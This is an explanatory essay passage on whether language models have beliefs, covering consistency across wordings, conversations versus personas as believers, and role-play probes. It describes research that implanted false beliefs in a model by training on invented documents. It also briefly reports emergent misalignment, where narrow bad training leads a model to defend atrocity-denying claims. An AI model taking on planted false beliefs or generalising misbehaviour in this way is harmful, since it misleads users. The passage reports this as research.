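| The fact is hard to reach | Failures cluster on certain forms of request | A change that doesn't supply the answer restores "Edinburgh" |
| The model holds it only in some contexts | Each context has its own steady answer, and the model reasons from it | Changing the context changes the conclusions as well as the answer |

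Steadiness alone cannot separate them, because a model that lacks the fact can still repeat a common answer or guess correctly.

The second reading is right in some cases, since Jang and colleagues restored missing answers about capital cities by copying in an internal state from a sentence about a different country. Whether a fact that is stored but not accessed counts as a belief depends on the theory of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which a robot's belief is a sentence stored in its memory that it is disposed to access on relevant occasions, so a stored fact without that access would count as knowledge only in a thin sense.

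The clearest evidence for the third reading comes from *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe false claims. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with ordinary web text. They then tested whether the model used the claim in other tasks, defended it under pressure and represented it internally as it represents true statements.

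Training on plausible falsehoods often passed all three tests. A model taught that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F could repeat the error in code for a smart oven. More absurd claims affected only some of the model's answers. After training on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated it.

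The model could calculate with the false law, but it had also retained the true one, and which it used depended on the task. Slocum and colleagues created this conflict on purpose, but ordinary training text also contains conflicting claims, so a prompt worded like one kind of source might elicit the claim found in that kind of source.

### Model, conversation or persona

Treating answers to many prompts as evidence of one belief assumes that the answers come from one believer. But a company may run the same model in millions of conversations at once, and the model can play many characters. If two wordings of a question get contradictory answers in separate conversations, the contradiction might be a disagreement between two believers rather than an inconsistency in one.

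Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" to entities tied to a thread of conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin consider three candidates the strongest. The first is the model as it runs in a single conversation. The second is the part of a conversation in which one persona, such as the helpful assistant, is active. The third is the set of mechanisms in the model that produce a given persona wherever it appears.

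Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's probability estimates depend on the reasoning it has just written. For 30 cases in each area, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then drew five independent probability estimates from each piece. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for one case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another, but usually less well than answers that followed the same piece as the decision.

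The weights give different conversations similar starting points, and the model then forms its opinion separately in each one. The weights should matter more for a fact the model doesn't have to work out, such as Scotland's capital. The model's judgment about a patient can differ between two conversations even when the wording is identical. Asking the question in both wordings within one conversation would avoid this problem, but the model could then copy its first answer.

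In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model believes what it says in character by having Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They used a probe to score claims that people of the time accepted but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

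Training on 300 answers in character made the model identify as the right person 98% of the time, but it raised the score of the period's false claims by only 0.05. When someone challenged such a claim, the model defended it 14% of the time. The effect was deeper in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The scores of false claims that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two sets of claims differ.

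Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the probe may detect something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Beckmann and Butlin also cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which the internal direction that separates true statements from false ones depended on the persona. If that holds generally, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant could give wrong results when the model plays a character. For light role-play, the evidence so far favours the simpler view that the persona changes the model's words more than its beliefs. A prompt that begins "You are Charles Darwin" is therefore a poor test of whether the model's knowledge of physics survives rewording.
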